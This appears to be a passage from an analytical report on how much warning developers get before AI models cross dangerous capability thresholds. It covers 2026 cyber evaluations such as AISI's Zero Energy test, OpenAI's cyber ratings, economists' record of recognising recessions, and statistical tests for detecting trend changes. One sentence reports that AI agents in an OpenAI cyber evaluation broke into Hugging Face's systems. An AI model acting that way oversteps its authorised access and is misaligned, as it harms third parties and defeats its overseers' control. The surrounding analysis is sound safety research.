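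### Cyber capability in 2026

Cybersecurity is an unusually good area for checking this reasoning because several organisations tested the same few models within months of each other. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of its index. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

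A seven-month jump would have used up a six-month buffer. On the schedule above, the developer would have been four months late in the worst case and two and a half on average. With a three-month jump, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the developer would still have been a month late in the worst case. These figures are hypothetical because Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with the whole industry's trend and Anthropic has published no cyber buffer measured in months.

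The loss of warning time also depends on which skill the threshold concerns. A threshold for exploiting software flaws might have lost all its warning time, while one for finding them lost very little. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit flaws, and Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding them. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, and more searching finds more flaws even if the searcher is no better. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

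Anthropic found out what Mythos Preview could do before releasing it widely, and restricted access. But the lack of warning meant it had to choose between holding back a finished product and releasing it with safeguards designed for a weaker model.

### The Zero Energy test

In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, a simulation in which a model attacks a small company's network with weak defences. No earlier model had managed this. AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy had stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberate weakness for models to find.

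Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
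| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, a few days before OpenAI released the model. It switched off the safeguards that normally limit what OpenAI's models will do in cybersecurity. The results therefore show what the models can do, which is what a capability threshold concerns, rather than what the public could get from them.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the other conditions. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would escape detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. AISI plans to test the two starting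 points separately next time. But the models had no login details or internet access, and AISI regards the results as a minimum.

These conditions make it hard to say how close the models are to defeating a real company's defences, but they matter less for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, never succeeded, while its successor did so in every completed run.

### How a pass-or-fail test goes from none to all

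A run of this sort counts as a success only if the model passes every stage. If a test has 32 stages, as The Last Ones does, and the model gets one independent try at each, a model that passes each stage 50 per cent of the time will almost never finish. At 90 per cent, it finishes only 3 per cent of its runs (0.9³²) and would probably fail all of twelve attempts. At 99 per cent it finishes 72 per cent of its runs, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 97 per cent and would probably succeed in all twelve.

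This shows how a score can stay at zero through years of improvement and then rise to nearly 100 per cent within a model generation or two. It isn't a literal description of Zero Energy, because real models can go back and try again. The small number of runs adds to the effect. By the usual 95 per cent standard, twelve failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22 per cent, and twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true rate as low as 78 per cent.

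Graded tests show a very large improvement in one generation, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but a less abrupt one than the change from constant failure to constant success that Zero Energy alone would suggest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, reports that average success on one set of full simulated attacks rose from 27 to 59 per cent. On another set, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category.

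The earlier simulation, The Last Ones, gave more warning because AISI also counted the steps each model completed. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished it but averaged 16 of its 32 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps and finished three runs in ten. Counting only complete attacks would have given no warning before Mythos Preview. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version finished six runs in ten, and that success was still rising at the limit AISI set on how much text a model could process. A score of zero may therefore partly reflect the testing budget. AISI likewise accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

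A developer that sets its alarm at the first complete success may therefore have a much smaller buffer than it thinks, because on a test like this one, the model that triggers the alarm may already succeed nearly every time.

It isn't clear which kind of bend happened in cyber capability. The title of the NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), suggests a jump. AISI revised its forecasts upwards several times during the year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing, which fits a change of slope better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos Preview was roughly what one should expect from a larger model given the time elapsed, and that the real break was developers' renewed ability to gain from making models larger. That would be a change of regime. A jump would be the most reassuring of the three for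 the next threshold, because the buffer before it would keep its old length, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with AISI's repeated revisions.

### The notice before OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical", and in less than seven months it assigned both ratings for the first time. A model rated High can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex intrusions. A model rated Critical can do this kind of work across many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

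On 10 December 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity. Scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and OpenAI expected upcoming models to continue that trend. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

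On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the previous night, after several days of tests, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

| Rating | Public warning | First model with the rating | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 57 days |
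| Critical | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

Neither period is long enough to build safeguards that take months, and the second is less than half the first. They also measure different things. In December OpenAI was forecasting what its upcoming models would do, although GPT-5.3 Codex may already have been in training. In August it was describing a model it had already tested. Astra already had its abilities during the additional 25 days OpenAI took to confirm them, so those days were advance notice only of the rating. The warning time before the capability itself may have been zero or negative.

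The result reached decision-makers within days, much faster than the one-month delay in the worked example, so slow reporting did not cause the loss of notice. The model that triggered the alarm might already have crossed the threshold, which left no buffer for fast reporting to preserve.

OpenAI made up some of the missing time by slowing down. It paused activities with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. It had already stopped some training for two weeks in July, after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating.

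The notice is longer if the High rating counts as the warning for Critical. OpenAI then had 208 days between the two ratings, which it used to improve its cyber safeguards with each release. Mythos Preview was ahead of Epoch AI's trend by a similar amount, seven months, so a single jump of that size could have taken a model from the High threshold all the way to Critical.

A harsher way to measure the notice lost is to ask whether an earlier model had already crossed the Critical threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) reported on 25 July that several safety experts had asked OpenAI this after the Hugging Face incident. If an earlier model had crossed, it did so at least 13 days before the warning of 7 August. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High. The Zero Energy results give that judgement some support, because GPT-5.6 Sol never managed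 an end-to-end attack on a hardened network, which is close to one of the two tests for Critical. But those results came out more than four months after the experts had asked.

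## How late economists recognise recessions

When AI progress speeds up, the warning time a developer loses depends partly on the recognition lag, the time between a change in trend and somebody identifying it. AI trends have changed too few times for anyone to estimate this lag well, but the record on recessions is much longer.

Economists almost always fail to forecast recessions. Once one has started, they usually need months to recognise it from late and incomplete figures.

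### Forecasts made before and during recessions

*How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts* (Loungani, 2000) examined private economists' predictions of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, for industrialised and developing countries from 1989 to 1998. The predictions came from a regular survey called Consensus Forecasts. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), called the forecasters' record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". He reported in a newspaper article, *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (2000), that a year in advance, the economists had predicted two of the 60 recessions that occurred around the world in the 1990s. Seven months beforehand, two-thirds were still undetected, and two months beforehand, about a quarter of the forecasts still showed growth.

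An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the work to 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 country-years, or 12 per cent. For each year, the survey provides up to 24 monthly forecasts, starting in January of the year before. The table shows how the average private forecast did at four points.

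| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Average over-optimism in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

In April of the year before, economists forecast only five of the 153 recessions, along with eight that never happened. In April of the recession year itself, they still failed to forecast 69 of the 153.

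Of the 70 recessions before 2008, the economists missed 64 per cent in April of the recession year and 29 per cent in October. These shares are close to Loungani's two-thirds and one quarter, so his "seven months" and "two months" probably count back from the end of the recession year. If so, many of the recessions he described as undetected had already begun.

Forecasts made in the year of the recession improved after that. From 2008 on, those made in April missed only 24 of 83 recessions. But 40 of the 83 fell in 2009, and by that April the financial crisis was hard to overlook. Forecasts made a year earlier hardly improved, missing 78 of the 83. Ahir and Loungani (2014), using a somewhat different number of countries, found that economists had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. In September 2009, with the crisis fresh in their minds, economists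 predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and were right about three. They again largely failed to foresee the recessions of 2011 and 2012.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

By the October before each recession year, the economists had lowered their growth forecasts for 134 of the 153 recession years, but only 14 of the forecasts had fallen below zero. In January 2008 they expected the American economy to grow by about 3 per cent in 2009. Over the next two years they gradually lowered that forecast to about −3 per cent.

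Forecasters who took in all the news at once would make revisions that nobody could predict from their earlier ones. An and colleagues tested this with the equation

later revision = α + β × earlier revision

The earlier revision runs from October to April, and the later one from April to October of the year being forecast. β would be zero if forecasters took in new information immediately. It was 0.35 for private economists and 0.21 for the IMF. When private economists lowered a forecast by one point over the winter, they typically cut it by about another third of a point by the autumn.

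In recession years, β fell to about 0.09 for private forecasts, too small to distinguish from zero. An and colleagues conclude that this kind of slowness disappears in recessions, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out some. Faster updating reduced the errors but did not prevent them. The forecasts were still far too high in April, and forecasters then lowered them by about 1.6 points more than in other years.

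Some of the over-optimism comes from how the study picks its years. In years chosen because growth turned out badly, forecasts will look too high on average even if the forecasters made perfect use of what they knew. If recessions occur in about one year in eight, the best single guess a year ahead will also nearly always be growth. The record is therefore weaker evidence of incompetence than it appears, though it is just as bad for anyone who needed the warning.

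### Why a second forecaster doesn't help much

The IMF, which publishes forecasts each April and October, did no better than private economists. Its forecasts missed 147 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before the recession and 40 in October of the recession year. The average private forecast missed 148 and 35. Across all years, the IMF's errors and the private errors had a correlation above 0.9. Private forecasts made in October for the following year were more accurate than the IMF's in 47 of the 63 countries, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14, while the IMF's were significantly more accurate in three.

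This similarity is puzzling because private and official forecasters answer to different people. Loungani suggested that they borrow from each other, and that in many countries both rely heavily on the government's own forecasts. If so, agreement between private and official forecasts is weak evidence that either is right.

In 2019 Andrew Brigden, chief economist at Fathom Consulting, published a larger count of the IMF's forecasts, covering 194 countries over 30 years. Of 469 recessions since 1988, the IMF had predicted four by the previous spring (two in Equatorial Guinea, one in Papua New Guinea and one in Nauru) and 13 by the previous autumn. It had also forecast recessions that never came, 24 times in spring and 23 times in autumn. This means 24 of its 28 spring forecasts of a recession the following year were wrong.

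By the spring of the recession year, the IMF was projecting 111 of the 469 slumps, or 24 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019). An and colleagues found that the IMF caught 53 per cent at the same stage. Much of the gap is probably because Fathom's wider sample includes many small economies with late or poor data. For advanced economies alone, Brigden put the figure at 41 per cent.

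### Economists missed booms too

An acceleration in AI is an upward change, so economists' record on booms is a closer comparison than their record on recessions. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. They found 175 booms, including the United States from 1997 to 1999 and China from 2005 to 2007.

On average, economists took longer to recognise unusually strong growth than a slump. Forecasts for boom years began at the usual level and started to rise around the middle of the year before, much as forecasts for recession years started to fall. But in December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low, whereas December forecasts for recession years had essentially caught up.

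The evidence on booms is thinner than the evidence on recessions. An and colleagues give only average forecasts for booms and don't count how many economists missed at each stage. Part of the December gap may come from later upward revisions to the data, which nobody could have foreseen. A boom in this sense can also last a single year, while a bend in AI capability is lasting by definition. Still, the finding rules out the simple explanation that economists miss recessions because they are habitually optimistic.

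### Recognising a recession that has begun

In late August 1990, a month into an American recession, US Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan told his colleagues that people who thought one had started were "reasonably certain to be wrong". The official announcement that a recession had begun came the following April, after it had ended.

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when American recessions began and ended. It looks for a significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It judges this from monthly figures for jobs, incomes, spending, sales and industrial production, without a fixed formula. A recession begins after a peak in activity and ends at a trough. The dates below come from the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*.

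| Peak | Announcement of the peak | Delay | Trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 months | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 months | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 months | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 months | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months | April 2020 |

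On average, the committee announced the start of a recession just over seven months late. In 1991 and 2020 the recession had already ended by the time of the announcement, and in 2001 it was in its last month. The committee announced recoveries even later, 8 to 21 months after the trough and about 15 months on average.

These delays overstate how long economists took to recognise recessions. The committee waits until it has no doubt and the data have been through their standard revisions, and it has not changed a date since its creation in 1978. In the autumn of 2008, most people knew the economy was in trouble without an NBER announcement. The delays measure how long it takes to be nearly certain, and a decision-maker who can accept some false alarms can act sooner.

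A simple rule can be faster but makes more mistakes. Rudebusch and Williams (2008) tested two rules in *Forecasting Recessions*, using GDP figures published about three months after each quarter. Counting any quarter of falling GDP as a recession identified 14 of the NBER's 21 recession quarters and gave five false alarms. The rule common in newspapers, two falling quarters in a row, gave two false alarms but identified only ten recession quarters and missed the recessions of 1980 and 2001. Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Statisticians can calculate this trade-off for any noisy series.

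### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, devised a quicker test based on unemployment. Her rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Averaging over three months smooths out noise, and the unemployment figures come out early in the following month. The rule detects recessions rather than forecasting them, and in the past it has usually given its signal within a few months of the start, much sooner than the NBER.

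The Sahm rule's best-known signal came on 2 August 2024, when July's figures raised the indicator to 0.53. Daniel's *This recession indicator is flashing red* (2024) reported the same day that Sahm herself doubted the signal. The economy had grown at annual rates of 1.4 and 2.8 per cent in the first two quarters of the year. The rule is based on a pattern in a small number of past cases, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) points out that no theory connects its exact criteria with recessions.

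Unemployment can rise because people lose their jobs or because more people start looking for work. The rule doesn't distinguish between the two, so a growing workforce can trigger it in a healthy economy. When it gave its signal in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, most of the rise came from an increase in the number of unemployed people and little from growth of the labour force, according to the economics blog Econbrowser (2024).

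The 2024 signal also depended on rounding. The financial blogger Mike Shedlock used unemployment rates with more decimal places and got 0.49, just below the rule's 0.5 threshold, according to Wikipedia's article *Sahm rule*.

The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still lists February 2020 as the latest peak. Since the committee has never taken more than a year to announce a peak, the 2024 recession signal was almost certainly false.

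The economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez have built a variant of the Sahm rule that adds job vacancies. It usually signals recessions earlier and fits them back to 1930, whereas the Sahm rule works only from the 1950s. Employ America, a research group, notes that people generally design such rules to have no false alarms in past data. A perfect past record is therefore partly a product of the design, and is weak evidence of how often the rule will fail in future.

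### A signal that forecasters ignored

Rudebusch and Williams used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, to examine whether forecasters were at least making good use of the information they had. Since 1968, the survey's panel, typically about 34 people, has estimated the probability that American GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four.

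They compared these answers with a model that uses a single number, the yield spread. This is the interest rate on ten-year US government debt minus the rate on three-month debt. A graph of interest rates against the length of the loan is a yield curve, and it usually slopes upwards. When the spread is negative, economists say the curve has inverted. The model is

probability that GDP falls = N(α + β × spread)

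where N is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β is negative, so a smaller spread means a higher probability. To keep the contest fair, Rudebusch and Williams re-estimated the model each quarter with only the data available at that time.

| Distance of the forecast | More accurate, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|
| Current quarter | Forecasters, but not significantly |
| One quarter ahead | Mixed results |
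| Two quarters ahead | Yield spread, but not significantly |
| Three or four quarters ahead | Yield spread, significantly |

This is probably because the spread reflects central bank policy. When the Federal Reserve raises short-term rates to slow the economy, those rates often rise above long-term rates, and output responds a few quarters later. Once a recession starts, the Federal Reserve may cut rates, and the model then predicts growth while the economy is shrinking. The spread therefore helps forecast a recession several quarters away but is almost no help in recognising one that has already started.

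Economists had published evidence of the yield spread's predictive power by the late 1980s, yet from 1988 to 2007 it still did better than professional forecasters at longer horizons. At four quarters ahead, the most accurate combination of the two forecasts gave the professionals no weight. Throughout the long expansions, they had put the chance that the economy would shrink in a given quarter at around 20 per cent. The spread still did better a year ahead when Rudebusch and Williams gave a missed recession four times the weight of a false alarm.

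Many times in those 20 years, forecasters acknowledged the signal's record but argued that it did not apply because the economy had changed or something unusual was affecting interest rates. That argument is sometimes correct, but a forecaster who makes it every time will miss the recession when it comes.

Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, repeated the analysis with the 2007–09 recession included and got the same result. A replication database, FORRT's *Forecasting Recessions*, lists another successful replication in 2024. But all this evidence comes from a small number of recessions. The NBER dates only two between 1988 and 2007.

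The 2019 forecasts show how hard such signals are to score. The yield curve inverted in March 2019, and 42 per cent of business economists in one survey expected a recession to begin in 2020. Fathom had also predicted a recession for 2020, because it thought tax cuts were overheating the American economy. A recession did begin in February 2020, but it was caused by a pandemic, which had played no part in any of these forecasts.

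### The recession of 2023

In late 2022 economists made the opposite mistake and predicted a recession that did not come. The Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate by 4.25 percentage points in a year, and the yield curve had inverted again. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), 38 forecasters expected growth of only 0.7 per cent in 2023. They put the chance that GDP would fall in the first quarter at 47.2 per cent, the highest reading since 2009 according to Yardeni QuickTakes, an investment commentary. InsuranceNewsNet's *Economists place 70% chance for recession in 2023* (2022) reported a separate December survey that put the chance of a recession in 2023 at 70 per cent.

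No recession came. A year later, forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) expected growth of 2.4 per cent for 2023, more than three times the earlier figure.

How badly economists did depends on which forecast you judge them by. A forecaster who gives a 47 per cent chance of a fall in GDP should expect no fall slightly more than half the time. Even the 70 per cent figure left a 30 per cent chance of growth. The clearest miss was in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022), whose 16 participants expected GDP to shrink at an annual rate of 1 per cent in the second half of 2023. The yield curve was also a poor guide, staying inverted for about two years without a recession.

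The forecasters were slow to adjust in this direction too. Halfway through the quarter, those surveyed in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) still put the chance that GDP would fall that quarter at 40.4 per cent.

Economists have remained worried about a recession since then, but none has followed. In late 2025 the Philadelphia Fed (2025) reported a 22.9 per cent chance of a fall in GDP that quarter, down from 29.6 per cent three months before. In spring 2026 forecasters raised their estimates of the risk for the following three quarters (Philadelphia Fed, *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*, 2026). By summer they had almost halved their estimate for the third quarter, from 25.1 to 13.3 per cent (Philadelphia Fed, *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*, 2026). For comparison, the United States has been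 in recession in about 13 per cent of months since 1959.

By late November the Sahm indicator stood at zero, and none of the four gauges in EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026) had given a signal. Macroeconomists in a December survey most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), and considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. However, Pringle (2026) reported in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* that the consultancy Oxford Economics had warned that the economy looked late in its cycle. It is too early to score these forecasts, and the record gives little reason to trust either the calm or the alarmed ones.

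### Why forecasters are slow

Economists recognise recessions late partly because the data are late. The first official estimate of a quarter's GDP appears about a month after the quarter ends, before several of its sources are available, and statisticians then revise it. For one period in 2015, early American figures showed a contraction and later ones showed solid growth (Econlife, 2018). Forecasters' models are also a problem. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* mentions the suggestion that they work well on average but break down in unusual times, which would also explain the missed booms. But late data cannot explain why forecasters neglected the yield curve, which is available immediately and never revised.

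The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that people smooth their forecasts too much, adjusting slowly to both good and bad news. The values of β above zero support him, and so do the missed booms. The average forecast changes every month in recession years, so laziness isn't the cause. Partial updating can also be sensible. A forecaster who can't tell a real change from noise should move only part of the way towards each new figure, and will look slow whenever the change turns out to be real.

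Incentives may discourage bold forecasts. Gary Shilling, a private forecaster, said that "whistle-blowers are unemployable" in his profession. A forecaster who wrongly predicts a recession stands out, while one who misses a recession has made the same mistake as many others. Fear of upsetting clients is unlikely to be the main cause, because official forecasters do no better than private ones and economists are also bad at predicting booms. The evidence for imitation is stronger. The San Francisco Fed (2002) cites a study of three countries in which the previous month's consensus strongly influenced individual forecasts. Imitation would make forecasters slow to predict both booms and recessions.

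Finally, some recessions may come from shocks that nobody could foresee, as Tyler Goodspeed, ExxonMobil's chief economist, argues in a 2026 book on four centuries of recessions. *This economist studied 400 years of recessions* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article about the book, reports that Goodspeed found no relationship between how long an expansion lasted and when the next recession came or how deep it was. He mainly blames wars and energy shocks. For example, he blames the oil price spike of June 2008 for the recession of that period and the attacks of 11 September for the 2001 recession.

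The NBER's dates fit both examples poorly, because they put the peaks in December 2007 and March 2001, about six months before the shocks that Goodspeed blames. When An and colleagues left out recessions that followed currency or debt crises, they also found that economists did about as badly, which suggests that such sudden crises aren't the main reason for the misses.

Unforeseeable shocks can explain why economists fail to forecast a recession, but not why they are slow to recognise one. The pandemic recession was probably the least foreseeable of the six since 1980, yet the NBER committee announced it fastest. Activity fell so far in March 2020 that the committee gave unusual weight to weekly claims for unemployment benefits, which it normally almost ignores, and decided that the fall counted as a recession even if it proved brief. The committee took a year to recognise the 2008 recession,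 which began gradually.

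## How soon a change of trend can be told from noise

A model that scores unusually well may mark the start of a bend in the trend, or it may just be a good model. Anyone watching the trend has to decide how far a score must depart from it before they act. Acting on small departures catches real bends early but also causes many false alarms. There are fewer false alarms if they wait for large departures, as the NBER does before it announces a recession, but they then act months later. A better test can reduce this trade-off but can't eliminate it.

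### An alarm on a single score

Suppose a capability index rises 15.5 points a year, slightly faster than the ECI has recently, and a new leading model comes out every two months. Each model should score about 2.6 points more than the last. Scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for a single recent model. An analyst who knows this trend raises an alarm when a model scores at least 4 points above it. The alarm is about the pace of progress, not how close a model is to a dangerous capability.

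If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, then without scatter the first model after the change scores 2.3 points above the old trend and the second scores 4.7 points above it, so the alarm comes after four months. If progress becomes only 1.3 times as fast, the gap grows by less than 0.8 points per release and passes 4 points at the sixth release, after a year. Both multiples are realistic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, and that METR's broader estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3.

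Detecting the change takes four months, but at 1.9 times the old pace a six-month buffer lasts only 3.2 months. A model that was at the alarm level when progress sped up would cross the threshold before the analyst knew of the change.

Scatter in the scores makes the alarm's timing vary by chance. After the larger speed-up, the alarm has a 20 per cent chance of coming at the first release and a 70 per cent chance of coming by the second. After the smaller one, the chance is 55 per cent within eight months and 91 per cent within a year. The smaller speed-up therefore often triggers the alarm earlier than the noise-free calculation suggests, but only because a score that was high by chance pushed the gap over the limit.

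Models can also score high by luck when the trend has not changed. On the old trend, each model has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring at least 4 points too high, which gives a 13 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If a 1.3-fold speed-up begins in one year out of ten, no speed-up will have begun in more than half of the years with an alarm.

### Page's cumulative-sum test

The rule above judges each score separately. Five models in a row could each score 3 points above the trend, which would be strong evidence of a bend, without triggering it. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a test for factory inspectors that adds up small departures. Applied to a capability index, it works as follows:

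1. Start a running total at zero.
2. When a new model comes out, subtract the score the old trend predicted from its actual score.
3. Subtract a fixed allowance from this gap, so that ordinary scatter doesn't build up.
4. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit.

In symbols,

new total = max(0, old total + gap − allowance)

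The reset stops a run of weak models from cancelling out the strong ones that follow. The allowance is usually about half the shift the analyst most wants to detect. The table shows the test after a 1.3-fold speed-up, with an allowance of 1 point and no scatter.

| Release after the bend | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.78 | 1.55 | 2.33 | 3.10 | 3.88 | 4.65 |
| Gap minus allowance | −0.23 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 2.10 | 2.88 | 3.65 |
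| Running total | 0 | 0.55 | 1.88 | 3.98 | 6.85 | 10.50 |

With a limit of 4 points, the alarm comes at the fifth release. With a limit of 8, it comes at the sixth.

Page judged a test by the average number of readings it takes before giving an alarm. That number should be high when nothing has changed, because any alarm is then false, and low after a change, because every extra reading adds delay. Raising the limit that triggers an alarm increases both numbers, but the delay grows roughly in proportion to the limit, while the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially.

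| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Delay at 1.9× | Delay at 1.3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gap of 3 points | 2.5 years | 4 months | 8 months |
| Single gap of 4 points | 7 years | 4 months | 12 months |
| Single gap of 6 points | 123 years | 6 months | 16 months |
| Running total of 4 points | 6.5 years | 4 months | 10 months |
| Running total of 8 points | 56 years | 6 months | 12 months |

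These delays again do not account for scatter. Page's test, with a limit of 8 on the running total, catches the small speed-up as quickly as the single 4-point gap does and gives about an eighth as many false alarms, but it catches the large speed-up two months later. A developer that mainly fears a sudden large acceleration therefore gains little from the test, which is most useful for slow changes that no single score would reveal.

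Every rule in the table would perform worse in practice than these figures suggest, because they are calculated as if the analyst knew the old trend exactly. The analyst actually has to estimate it from past models. With two years of data, covering twelve models, the error in the extended line reaches about 2 points by the sixth new release, which is as large as the scatter. A slow departure from the line may then mean that the trend has bent or that the analyst drew the line slightly too low. Waiting for more releases doesn't fully solve this, because the line becomes less reliable the further it extends.

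### Why forecasts stay wrong after a bend

Forecasters tend to repeat the same mistake until they recognise a bend. In work from the 1990s onwards, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry classified the causes of forecast errors. They showed that many, including badly estimated coefficients and even some real changes in how variables relate to each other, do limited damage as long as the averages stay the same. Systematic failure comes mainly from a shift in a series' average level or average growth. Most forecasting models predict a return to the past average, and they keep doing so after the average shifts, so their errors keep the same sign.

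One remedy is to add the latest error to the next forecast. If a model scores 3 points more than the trend predicted, the forecaster raises the next prediction by 3 points. The forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the trend has changed, but the correction also carries the scatter in the latest score into the next forecast. If the trend has not changed and scores scatter independently around it with variance σ², the ordinary forecast has an error variance of σ² and the corrected one has 2σ², because its error includes the scatter in both the latest score and the next one.

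In the example, σ is 2 points. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points, of a forecast made one release ahead.

| Forecast | No change | 1.3× speed-up | 1.9× speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, first release after the bend | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Old trend, third release | 2.0 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Old trend, sixth release | 2.0 | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Corrected by latest error, any release | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

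The correction improves the forecast from the second release after a 1.9-fold speed-up and from the third after a 1.3-fold one. The corrected forecast still lags behind the new trend, because each correction is one release out of date. Forecasting with a line through the last two scores would remove that lag, but the typical error would be 4.9 points even if the trend had not changed.

Forecasters often adjust only partly to a possible change of trend. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. The trend since 2024 on the tasks METR was then using, a doubling every 109 days, would have given more than 60 hours.

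By early March, METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, a level the long-run trend would not have reached until the end of July. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", though she didn't take the 12 hours literally. Her partial correction was sensible given how little she could tell from the data, but her forecasts still lagged far behind actual progress.

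### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90 per cent increase in the rate. It also found that time horizons began growing 40 per cent faster around October 2024.

The first public hint of a faster trend came in March 2025, when the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues, noted that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, rather than every seven. Only six models supported the faster figure, too few to establish it.

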